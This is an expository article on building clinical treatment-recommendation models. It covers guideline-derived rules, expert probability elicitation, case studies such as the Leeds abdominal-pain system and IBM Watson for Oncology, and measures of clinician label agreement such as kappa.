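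True effect modifiers are hard to find even in randomised trials. Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that looked for them, or for risk magnification, in data from 162 trials. They judged that 24 reports had found differences both credible and large enough to affect treatment. Models that sorted patients by overall risk met the credibility criteria in 87% of cases, compared with 32% for models that searched for effect modifiers directly. The searches tested a median of 17 traits. If none of 17 independent traits mattered, there would be a 58% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% test of significance. Twelve reports searched trials in which the treatment had no overall effect. Eleven of them claimed to have found patients who responded differently, but only three of those claims were credible. A rule that begins "if T" should therefore cite a comparison of the treatments in people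 with and without T, preferably repeated in a second set of patients. Without such a comparison, the sensible default is the treatment that does best on average.

### From sentences to rules

Writing a rule means turning a sentence into conditions, an action and exceptions. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026; not the Shen group from the cardiac-arrest study) used a language model to do this on a large scale. They started with 37,970 guideline documents and kept 841, all from American sources, after removing poor, incomplete and duplicate ones. The model picked out 4,750 possible recommendations, and the team dropped 127 near-duplicates and 827 that had no clear condition and action. The model then produced a decision tree for each of the remaining 3,796, and the 2,793 trees that passed automatic checks became short computer programs.

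The team then ran the programs on invented patients to produce training questions. Some questions change one fact, such as a test result, and ask how the recommendation changes. Training on these questions raised a nine-billion-parameter model's average score on four medical benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.9%. Training the same model on the raw text of guidelines lowered its score by 4.8 points, so converting the guidelines into rules seems to have helped. But one of the benchmarks consists of exam questions and the other three ask for a diagnosis. In a separate test on guidelines not used in training, the trained model chose the right action in 68.3% of cases, compared with 58.7% before training. Another language model supplied the answers counted as right. The evaluation did not measure outcomes in patients who received the recommended treatment.

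The automatic checks confirmed that each program ran and matched its tree, but not that it matched the guideline. The team compared two rules with their sources. The diabetes diagnosis rule was faithful, but the rule on collecting urine from children with a suspected kidney infection was not. The guideline calls for a catheter if a clean sample is not reliably available. The program did not give this exception priority, so it could recommend both the clean sample and the catheter. The error affected four of the six what-if questions made from that rule. Two rules are too few to show how common such errors are, but clinicians could estimate this by checking a random sample of rules against the original text.

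Training can also make a model better at following a guideline's steps but worse at reaching the right answer. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* compared ways of training one model on cancer guidelines. Training on the steps as well as the answers raised its score for following the guideline from 53.1 to 71.3, but lowered its accuracy from 78.0 to 64.0. Rewarding the steps only when the answer was correct gave better results on both measures, with 73.5 for following the guideline and 82.5 for accuracy.

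### Rules from a graph

Instead of reading studies, some teams take their rules from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between diseases and drugs, such as "indicated for" or "interacts with". Cho, Zhang and Chunara (2026), in *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, used one to build CLINPIVOT, a set of 20,000 multiple-choice questions for training and testing models. Each question starts from a disease and a drug indicated for it. Most then add an allergy, a second illness or another medicine that rules the drug out, and the correct label becomes a different indicated drug with no conflict recorded in the graph. For example, a beta blocker is a reasonable drug for high blood pressure, but not if the patient has asthma. Other questions offer a tempting drug that is not approved for the disease, and the correct answer is to stay with the original.

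This is a sensible thing to test. Six large language models released between 2024 and early 2026 scored only 62% to 69% on it, although all six scored above 93% on a standard medical exam benchmark. A much smaller model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.9% after training on CLINPIVOT questions about other diseases.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the graph's missing links, noisy relations and outdated sources carry over into the labels. Missing links are particularly harmful because the procedure counts a drug as permitted when the graph records nothing against it. If nobody entered a dangerous interaction, the dangerous drug can be labelled the correct answer, and a model trained on that label learns to choose it. The links also have no effect sizes, so the graph can't be used to rank two permitted drugs. The other options may include further drugs indicated for the disease, so a model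 could choose an acceptable treatment and be marked wrong. A language model screened the questions and removed 13% as unsound or uncertain, but it could not correct a label. Cho and colleagues report no score for clinicians, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall from 100% is due to the models.

### Weights set by intuition

When several rules apply to one patient, teams have to decide how much each rule counts, and they often do this with points. The antidepressant team might give mirtazapine two points if the patient sleeps badly and subtract one if she is overweight, choosing these numbers by intuition.

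*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) offers a respectable defence of such guesses. It compared people's predictions with simple weighted sums of the same information. A "proper" model uses weights fitted to data to make its predictions as accurate as possible. An "improper" model uses weights set some other way, such as by intuition, by making them all equal, or even at random, provided that each has the right sign. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and what happened, where 1 is perfect.

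| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

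Equal weights did better than the judges in every row, and better than fitted weights in every row except the first, which had 861 patients for fitting. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal ones.

The exact weights matter surprisingly little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. People are much better at knowing which variables matter, and in which direction, than at combining them. In one study, doctors described biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used their descriptions did.

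Dawes requires the variables to be on a common scale and each to have a known direction. Overlap between variables also matters, as Dawes shows with an example from the Denver police. Officials choosing a new bullet could not agree how to weigh its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting all three equally. The two risks turned out to be almost the same thing, so one property got two-thirds of the weight. In the antidepressant tool, points for insomnia and points for a high depression score would overlap in the same way, because the depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep.

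None of this applies to choosing between treatments. If a patient's expected outcome is *p* on B and *p* + *d* on A, the choice depends only on *d*. Predicting outcomes well mostly means getting *p* right, since patients usually differ far more in how ill they are than in how much better one drug suits them than another. In the constructed example, *p* is 30% or 50% depending on T, while *d* is 10 points for everybody, so a score based on T would predict outcomes well but wouldn't help choose a treatment.

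Dawes's tasks ranked people, such as applicants or patients, but a recommender ranks treatments for one person. Factors that help or hurt equally under every treatment don't affect that ranking. Only effect modifiers do, because they change how the treatments compare. Crude weights are safe only if their signs are right, and the sign of an effect modifier is what experts are least likely to know. A wrong sign shifts the recommendation towards the worse drug.

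Rough weights are easier to defend when a team has already estimated each drug's effect on each outcome and uses the weights only to combine the outcomes, because everyone agrees that remission is good and weight gain is bad. The team can state other weights as a difference between two drugs in percentage points of remission, and set them to zero where no study has compared the drugs. It can then halve and double the weights and count how many recommendations change. If many do, the recommendations depend largely on guesses.

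### Rules that go out of date

A rule from the early 1980s to give flecainide for irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would have looked reasonable until a trial showed that the drug was killing people. Guidelines don't reliably flag such changes. The cardiology guidelines averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 for describing how and when their publishers would update them, and the European ones averaged 1.0. NCCN panels revise their cancer guidelines every year, so a rule copied from one could be out of date within months.

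Rules taken from old guidelines aren't necessarily wrong, but someone has to check them. When several documents matched, the MedGuideX team kept only the newest copy in its collection, which could still be old. At least two of the guidelines behind its rules, on exercise in diabetes and on kidney infections in children, date from 2010. In cardiothoracic surgery, about a fifth of the 24 guidelines in *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery* appeared in 2014 or earlier.

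Each rule needs a record of the trials and guideline behind it, the guideline's version and date, the date of the last literature search, the certainty of the evidence, the patients the rule covers, and a date for its next review. Each training label should also list the rules that produced it, because deleting a bad rule fixes a tool that applies its rules directly but not a model already trained on its labels. To fix the model, the team has to find and correct every label the rule produced, then retrain the model.

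## Collecting judgements from clinicians

Published trials will leave the antidepressant team with gaps. If no study has compared mirtazapine with sertraline in people who sleep badly, the team can either ignore sleep or ask psychiatrists what they expect. Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues made an early case for asking in *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis* (1969). They thought computer diagnosis had changed little in practice mainly because large, searchable collections of patient data did not exist. They proposed using physicians' own probability estimates instead, provided researchers obtained them properly, and the way researchers do this has turned out to matter a great deal.

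### Cases, clinicians and answers

The team first has to decide whether the psychiatrists will judge real patients or invented ones. Invented cases, often called vignettes, raise no privacy problems and can cover rare combinations of illnesses. The team can also change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changes. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Differential Diagnosis* cites an analysis by Evans and colleagues, who concluded that vignettes can closely reflect what clinicians do in real life. That is a good reason to trust vignettes as a record of clinicians' habits, but the patients in them may still be unrealistic. If the writer of a case forgets a complication, it will be missing from the training data. Writers also tend to choose interesting patients. If 30 of 100 invented patients drink heavily and only 10 in 100 real ones do, a model trained on the invented cases will overestimate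 how common heavy drinking is. A sensible compromise is to draw real records at random, then edit copies of them to cover the rare combinations.

Adding more clinicians improves the average estimate only up to a point, because their mistakes overlap. Suppose each psychiatrist's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points, and the errors of any two psychiatrists correlate at 0.3 because they read the same textbooks. The average of *n* estimates is then typically off by 20 × √(0.3 + 0.7/*n*) points, which is 14.6 for three psychiatrists, 12.2 for ten, and never less than about 11. If the team recruits three psychiatrists whose errors correlate at only 0.1, perhaps because they trained in different countries, their average is typically off by 12.6 points. This is nearly as accurate as the average of the ten psychiatrists, and much cheaper to collect.

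The team's written definition lets the psychiatrists see only what the general practitioner knew on the day. The model should receive the same facts.

Finally, the team chooses the form of the answer. Naming a treatment is quickest but hides near-ties, and a ranking doesn't show how far apart the drugs are. Probabilities carry the most information, but clinicians are often bad at estimating them. *Estimating disease likelihood*, a commentary in an Australian medical journal, discusses a survey in which doctors estimated the chance of disease in three written cases. Only slightly more than half came within 20 percentage points of the "correct" figure for angina and stroke, and fewer than one in ten did for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg). Most guessed too high. The commentary objects that each "correct" figure was the middle of a range. This makes the doctors look somewhat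 worse than they were, but a 20-point margin is already generous.

Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* describes a study of junior doctors treating fractures in an emergency department. The doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct.

Some of these errors don't harm a recommender. Suppose the true chances of remission on three drugs are 35%, 40% and 45%, and a psychiatrist says 55%, 60% and 65%. Every figure is 20 points too high, but the order and the differences are right, so the choice between the drugs doesn't change. The errors would matter if the tool also advised on whether to prescribe anything. *Generating pre-test probabilities* similarly notes that in diagnosis, overestimating the probability of disease can lead to unnecessary treatment,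 and underestimating it can lead to extra tests or no treatment. For choosing a drug, the dangerous errors are those that differ between drugs, and a psychiatrist who mostly prescribes one of the three could easily make them.

### The abdominal-pain experiment in Leeds

The best-known test of clinicians' estimates comes from diagnosis, where doctors can eventually learn the right answer. In the early 1970s, Tim de Dombal and colleagues at Leeds built a program for patients who arrived at hospital with sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the history and examination on a form, and the program calculated the probability of each of seven conditions, including appendicitis and pain with no specific cause. Hasman explains that the group chose this problem because such patients are common, there are few possible diagnoses, and surgery usually reveals the correct one.

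The program needed a large table showing how often each finding occurs in each condition. The group could fill it in by surveying patients, which was slow, or by asking clinicians. Several researchers at the time favoured asking clinicians because it would make big surveys unnecessary.

In 1972 Leaper, de Dombal and colleagues at Leeds tested two versions of a diagnostic system on the same 472 patients. One used data from 600 earlier patients, and the other used probability estimates from six clinicians. According to *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, a review for the US Navy by Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), the version with patient data was right in 91.1% of cases and the version with estimates in 82.2%, which means 42 and 84 wrong diagnoses respectively. The Leeds group concluded that large surveys of real patients were still necessary.

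The Leeds clinicians had to supply hundreds of actual frequencies, a much harder task than the one in Dawes's work on simple weighted sums. Dawes mostly asked people to pick the variables and say whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Rough weights did well there, but that result doesn't necessarily extend to estimating frequencies.

Other experiments of the period gave mixed results. Rogers and colleagues report that Birk's group made the same comparison in 1974 and got 84% with medical records but less than 70% with physicians' estimates. They also cite a 1971 study by Gustafson's group in which a system built on estimates did as well as one built on patient data, and took less time and money to develop. So a team can't tell beforehand whether clinicians' estimates will do worse than patient data.

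### How one bad estimate spreads

The Leeds program combined its numbers with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a disease once a sign has appeared:

P(disease | sign) = P(sign | disease) × P(disease) / P(sign)

P(disease) is the prior probability, or how common the disease is among such patients before anyone looks for the sign. P(sign) is the proportion of these patients who have the sign, whether or not they have the disease.

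In a constructed example, 10% of 1,000 patients have the disease. The sign is present in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, but a clinician asked for the second figure, the false-positive rate, guesses 5%.

| | True rate, 20% | Guessed rate, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease and the sign | 80 | 80 |
| Patients with the sign but not the disease | 180 | 45 |
| Probability of disease, given the sign | 80 / 260 = 31% | 80 / 125 = 64% |

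The clinician knew exactly how common the disease was and how often it produces the sign, but one wrong number still doubled the estimated probability of disease. If surgeons relied on this estimate and operated whenever the probability passed 50%, they would operate on all 260 patients with the sign, including 180 who don't have the disease.

The error grows as findings accumulate. With a second sign of the same kind, independent of the first, the true probability rises to 64% and the estimate based on guesses rises to 97%. Real signs are often not independent, which tends to make the program even more overconfident.

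False-positive rates are probably harder to estimate than the other figures in the table, because surgeons remember patients with appendicitis and their symptoms more clearly than the many people who had the same tenderness and went home the next day. This may explain the Leeds result, but Leaper's group compared final diagnoses and did not work out which kinds of estimate were wrong.

An antidepressant recommender built this way would have the same weakness. A psychiatrist may remember clearly that many patients who recovered on mirtazapine had been sleeping badly. But poor sleep is also common among patients who did not recover on it, and unless the psychiatrist knows roughly how common, that memory is little help in judging whether the drug suits poor sleepers.

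### What happened to the Leeds system

The group went on using patient data. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a much larger study of 16,737 patients in eight British hospitals. The program now compared each new patient with 6,000 others from 13 countries. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the system was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

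These comparisons are between one period and a later one, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed. The computer was also only part of what the doctors received. Four of the hospitals tried the parts separately. In those hospitals, the paper form alone raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. More than half the gain therefore came with the form, which made doctors ask every patient the same questions.

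Hasman describes how the Leeds group checked whether different clinicians understood each question in the same way, dropped the questions that failed, and wrote definitions for the rest. The antidepressant team would need to do the same with "sleeps badly". One psychiatrist could take it to mean waking at four every morning and another lying awake until one, and their labels would then apply to different kinds of patient.

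Even so, the program did less well outside Leeds. Its most probable diagnosis matched the final one in about 68% of the 5,739 cases in which doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known, compared with over 90% in Leeds. Doctors often didn't bother to enter obvious cases, but counting those raised the figure only to a little over 70%. More junior doctors were collecting the findings, which may explain some of the drop. Hasman adds that doctors elsewhere used the same words differently, and that local referral habits change how common each disease is among the patients who arrive. Real frequencies from one place may therefore not apply in another, and the same goes for an expert's experience.

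### An elicitation procedure with a test built in

Elicitation is the structured collection of expert judgements. *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 2013) describes an exercise from the late 1980s at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The exercise was especially valuable because it checked the experts' numbers against new patients. The hospital received about 200 newborn babies with suspected heart disease each year, and wanted a program to help its doctors diagnose them over the telephone so that treatment could start before the babies travelled to the hospital.

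The team first listed 27 diseases and 24 questions, each question with two to five possible answers. For every disease, three children's heart specialists estimated the proportion of newborns who would show each finding, which came to 999 separate judgements.

The three specialists agreed on a range for each estimate, because the researchers did not want false precision. For example, they expected 30% to 40% of babies with hypoplastic left heart, in which the left side of the heart is underdeveloped, to make a grunting noise.

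The researchers turned each range into a single number by taking its midpoint, then rescaled the midpoints for each question to add up to 100%. For a baby with aortic stenosis (a narrowed outlet from the heart), the specialists gave heart failure a 90–95% chance of being the main problem and a murmur without symptoms a 2–7% chance. The midpoints, 92.5% and 4.5%, became 95.4% and 4.6%.

The researchers then tested whether the specialists were well calibrated, meaning that findings they called 70% likely occurred about 70% of the time. They waited for 200 new cases, with diagnoses confirmed at the hospital by ultrasound or by a tube passed into the heart, and grouped the estimates by size. Of 297 findings that the specialists had put at between 41% and 50%, 131 occurred, or 44%, which is impressive. The specialists did less well when they were certain. Of 3,210 findings that they had called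 impossible, 74 occurred. Such zeros are dangerous in a program that uses Bayes' rule, because a single finding judged impossible for a disease rules out that disease, whatever else the doctor reports. Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed reading every 0% as a range from 0% to 4%.

They also gave each estimate a Brier score. For a question with several possible answers, this is half the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. One baby with aortic stenosis had a murmur without symptoms, the finding given a probability of 4.6%, and that estimate scored 0.91. The average over 3,944 estimates was 0.12.

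A raw score depends on how much a disease varies from baby to baby as well as on the quality of the expert's estimates. An expert who correctly says 50% still scores 0.25 every time. The researchers therefore subtracted the score that a perfectly calibrated expert would get on average with the same probabilities. Suppose an expert says 90% to a series of yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. Her average score is 0.17, a calibrated expert's would be 0.09, and the excess of 0.08 shows that her estimates are too extreme. A negative figure would show that they are too cautious. The specialists' estimates were generally good but tended to be too extreme.

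The choice of score affects what experts have an incentive to say. If the team scored the unsquared gap between estimate and event, an expert who believed an event was 60% likely would do best by saying 100%. Her average gap would be 0.40, compared with 0.48 if she said 60%. With squared gaps, her average would be 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%. Scores that reward honesty in this way are called proper scoring rules, and a team that pays or ranks its experts should use one.

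Finally, the ranges let the program learn from new patients. The researchers assumed, somewhat arbitrarily as they say, that there was about a two-to-one chance of the true figure lying inside the range. On that reading, a range with midpoint *m* and half-width *h* is worth about as much evidence as

*n* = *m*(1 − *m*) / *h*²

real patients. For 30–40%, this is 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05², or 91 patients, of whom 32 grunted. The hospital then saw 19 babies with the disease whose records covered grunting, and seven of them grunted. The combined estimate is 39 out of 110, or 35.5%, hardly different from where it started. Had the specialists said 20–50%, their opinion would have counted for only ten patients, and the 19 real babies would have outweighed it. Experts who admit to being unsure are corrected quickly, and those who are confidently wrong take years to put right.

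The specialists' worst mistake in the exercise was about heart disease that needed no urgent treatment. They thought that every baby's main problem would be a murmur without symptoms, but only 11 of 21 babies fitted that description, and five were reported to have heart failure. The specialists had been thinking of what they would find in their own hospital, whereas the records contained what another doctor had said over the telephone, so the mistake may be due more to the question than to the experts. The psychiatrists could go wrong in the same way if they pictured the patients in their own clinics, who are usually more ill than those in general practice.

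Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest that these estimates were more accurate than the Leeds ones because doctors had studied the signs of congenital heart disease more carefully than those of abdominal pain. If so, experts' estimates are least accurate where good data are lacking, which is where a team most needs them. However, the heart disease study tested the probabilities themselves while the Leeds study tested the final diagnoses, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

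The antidepressant team could copy most of this procedure, with two improvements. The heart specialists were never told what a range was supposed to mean, so the team should explain it to the psychiatrists, for example as "you would bet two to one that the true figure lies inside". The psychiatrists should also work separately, as the team's definition requires, because a range agreed by three people doesn't show who was wrong.

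Even with a better procedure, the team can check a psychiatrist's estimates for sertraline only in patients who took sertraline, and the patients who took mirtazapine may have been different to begin with. She could therefore be well calibrated on both drugs and still be wrong about which one suits a particular patient.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson, IBM's cancer adviser, is the most prominent product built on clinicians' treatment choices. In 2012 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed to have its doctors train it. Most of what is publicly known about the training comes from two investigations by the health news site STAT. The first, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, reported that Watson's advice came from what a couple of dozen doctors at the hospital had taught it, not from medical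 journals, as was commonly believed. Watson searched journals only to find articles to display beside its advice.

A STAT reporter sat in on a session to train IBM's Watson on bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers and three cancer doctors, one specialising in surgery, one in radiation and one in drugs, had to sort treatments into green (recommended), orange (an alternative) and red (not recommended). They discussed whether Watson should recommend removing the bladder when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that the operation seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, didn't lengthen their lives. The group then considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation specialist called this the hard part, because there was little evidence and they had no way to know whether a treatment should be green.

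The doctors had to choose a colour anyway. They had plenty of evidence for some of the other scenarios and little for many, but a green rating looks the same in both cases. The panel also had only one surgeon, so its judgements about surgery in effect reflected one person's experience. If the doctors had given probabilities with ranges, as the heart specialists did, they could have used narrow ranges for the well-studied cases and wide ones for the guesses.

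Later sessions were to use real patients from the hospital, so that repetition would reinforce the training. Even then, Watson would be trained on which treatment the doctors preferred for those patients, not on whether the patients had lived or died.

Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this to STAT as "a very unapologetic bias" based on the doctors' vast experience, which he considered the next best thing to randomised trials. He said the hospital followed the evidence where there was any, and wanted to share its judgement with doctors who rarely see the less common cancers. His argument has some merit. The same article describes a hospital in the capital of Mongolia that had no cancer specialists and followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. For patients there, the realistic alternative was a generalist with little or no cancer training.

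However, experience is weaker evidence than Seidman's comparison suggests, because doctors don't see how the same patients would have done on the rejected treatment. The preferences also came from one wealthy American hospital. Researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. A hospital in Thailand followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, so it had to adapt Watson. Taewoo Kang, a Korean surgeon, could not work out why Watson sometimes suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. The supporting study it displayed was of patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes.

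### What IBM's slides alleged

The second investigation, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), drew on parts of two slide presentations. Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, gave them to colleagues in June and July 2017. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

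Norden largely blamed the training cases. The hospital's doctors had made them up, and one or two doctors per cancer supplied the recommendations. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. Some recommendations differed from NCCN guidelines. IBM executives had been telling customers that the advice was based on data from real patients.

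In one example detailed in the slides, Watson had recommended chemotherapy plus the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its US label carried the strongest type of warning against giving it to patients who are already bleeding seriously. STAT does not report how the error arose. The model may have had little or no chance to learn this exception because few or none of the invented lung-cancer patients were bleeding. A hand-written rule forbidding the drug in such patients would have prevented the error, regardless of how the rest of the system had learned.

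Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the example came from system testing and that the man was not a real patient. It took the episode as proof that testing matters. It said that training had started with the records of past patients in 2014, while the product was still in development, and that IBM then decided that invented patients, designed to resemble groups of the hospital's real ones, would work better. Cancer care was changing so fast that the treatments in old records went out of date. The records also show only the one treatment each patient received, whereas doctors can mark several options as reasonable for an invented patient.

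The first of these points is a strong argument for collecting new labels. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, had told STAT that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed worldwide in a single week after one conference presentation. But new labels don't require invented patients. The hospital could have taken descriptions of real patients from its files, removed the old treatment, and asked its doctors what they would do today. Inventing the cases didn't keep Watson up to date either. Kris admitted that updating it had been a struggle, and Norden's slides included the same complaint.

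The hospital confirmed that the training cases were invented, and both investigations reported that the doctors' preferences determined the advice. But the claim that Watson often gave inaccurate or unsafe advice comes from Norden's slides, which record complaints by IBM's specialists and customers. The parts of the slides that STAT saw don't give an error rate. Nobody has shown that the advice injured a patient. STAT states that the documents don't mention any actual harm, and a doctor who saw bevacizumab recommended for a bleeding man would very probably have ignored the recommendation.

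The lack of reported harm to patients is weak reassurance, because at the time of the first investigation IBM had not run a clinical trial of Watson or published a study of its effect on patients. Most of the public research only counted how often Watson agreed with doctors. Harm would have been most likely in places like the Mongolian hospital, where nobody on the staff was trained to spot a bad recommendation, though good advice would also have helped most there.

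Norden suggested that IBM either train Watson on more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum number, or base its recommendations on standard guidelines, adapt them to each country, and mark Memorial Sloan Kettering's own approaches separately. The second option would at least have shown a doctor in Seoul which advice came from guidelines and which was one hospital's preference. IBM told STAT that it had released 11 updates in the previous year, including national guidelines for several cancers. STAT could not establish whether IBM had adopted either suggestion.

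## Measuring disagreement and combining labels

One or two doctors supplied Watson's recommendations for each type of cancer, so IBM had little chance of learning how often another specialist would have answered differently. The antidepressant team has three psychiatrists. Suppose it also records which drug each one rates highest for each patient. The psychiatrists will sometimes differ, and the team needs to know why before it combines their choices.

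### Collecting labels that can be compared

The psychiatrists label the same patients without seeing each other's answers or a model's. Some weeks later, the team gives them about a tenth of the cases again, unannounced and in a different order. The team then calculates how well the labels agree and sends the disputed cases to an adjudicator. Finally, someone checks a random sample of all the cases, including those on which everybody agreed.

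*Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* describes a careful version of the blind stage. After training by a senior haematologist, four cancer specialists used years of hospital records to answer questions about 100 patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Two of them reviewed each patient, and the software hid their answers from each other. They ignored anything dated after a set cut-off and could abstain if the record did not support an answer. The two specialists agreed directly on 326 of 500 answers.

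The repeated cases show how much of the disagreement is carelessness. Suppose two clinicians hold identical views about two drugs, but each ticks the wrong box in one case in 20. They will agree in 0.95² + 0.05² of cases, or about 90%, and the remaining 10% will look like a difference of opinion. If each clinician also disagrees with herself on about 10% of the repeats, the team can attribute the gap to slips. In *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, clinicians who relabelled the images after three weeks agreed with themselves almost perfectly. But a clinician can make the same mistake twice, so consistent labels can still be wrong.

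### Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two clinicians choose between treatments A and B for 100 patients:

| | Clinician 2 chooses A | Clinician 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 chooses A | 85 | 5 |
| Clinician 1 chooses B | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 patients. But each of them chooses A 90% of the time, so if they had handed out their answers at random, both would have chosen A for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of patients and B for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. That makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters cover:

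κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If both treatments had been equally common, with 45 agreements on each, the same 90% agreement would have given a κ of 0.80. Some statisticians consider this unfair because clinicians do not choose answers at random. The low κ is still a useful warning here, because at least one clinician chose B for 15 patients but both chose it for only five. A recommender trained on these labels would have very little reliable information about when to choose B.

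The myeloma specialists also answered questions about a small set of intensive-care patients. On the simplest questions they agreed 75% of the time, but κ was only 0.34 because most of the answers were "false". On the hardest questions they agreed 79% of the time and κ was 0.73, though these figures come from only 14 answers.

Some versions of kappa can be high even when clinicians agree poorly on one of the labels. The clinicians in the chest X-ray study scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on a version that fixes chance agreement at 50%, whatever the labels' frequencies. Yet their agreement was 0.97 on absent findings and only 0.25 on present ones. The two clinicians in the table would score 0.80 on the same version. A team should therefore publish the whole table and state which kappa it used.

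Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Each patient's score is the share of rater pairs that agree. If two psychiatrists choose sertraline and one chooses mirtazapine, one of the three pairs agrees, so the score is 1/3. The observed agreement is the average score across patients. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. Kappa is then calculated with Cohen's formula.

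Neither version is meant for probabilities. The antidepressant team could instead report how much the psychiatrists typically disagree, in percentage points, about the difference between two drugs, because the choice of drug depends on that difference.

### Eleven consultants and 60 cases

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied how disagreement among clinicians affects the models trained on their labels, in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 hourly patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). They saw six values: the doses of two drugs that support blood pressure, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. Their agreement on these records (Fleiss' κ) was 0.383. One consultant gave the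 middle grade, C, to 37% of the records and another gave it to 3%.

The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's grades. They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left the unit alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Cohen's κ between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss' κ was 0.174 for the patients who left alive and 0.267 for those who died. So the grade a model gave a Bern patient depended heavily on which Glasgow consultant's grades it was trained on.

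To test accuracy, the researchers counted A as correct for a patient who left alive, E as correct for one who died, and B to D as always wrong. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254, which here is the share of records it got right.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also tried a majority vote of only the consultants whose labels were "learnable", meaning that a model trained on some of a consultant's labels could predict the rest. The consultants' labels scored between 0.50 and 0.77 on this test, and the vote included only those above 0.7. A model trained on this vote had an F1 score of 0.438 on the Bern records, better than almost all the single-consultant models. They conclude that teams should check learnability before they take a vote.

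That is plausible, since a consultant who applies her own rules inconsistently adds noise. But the result is weaker than it looks, because a program that graded every patient A would have scored 0.50, more than either vote. The models lost a point each time they chose a middle grade, so the selective vote may have scored higher partly because it used the extreme grades more. Two of the three consultants with highly learnable labels also had the models that recognised the most patients about to leave alive.

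A second experiment gives more reason for doubt. It averaged each model's grades over five hours and tried different cut-offs for turning the average into a prediction. When the cut-offs were lenient, so that middling averages also counted as predictions, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one. The correlation between learnability and accuracy on the Bern patients was −0.51, compared with 0.51 in the first experiment. Labels can also be perfectly learnable but useless, as they would be if a consultant graded every patient C.

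Sixty cases are very few, and hardly any were graded E. Two models trained on the same consultant's grades for different sets of 60 patients might disagree, so the low κ between models isn't entirely due to differences between the consultants. The consultants judged how ill each patient was, not whether the patient would leave or die within the hour, and many patients arrive extremely ill and survive. The researchers had no outcomes for the Glasgow patients to check the grades against. They suggest repeating the study with many more consultants and cases.

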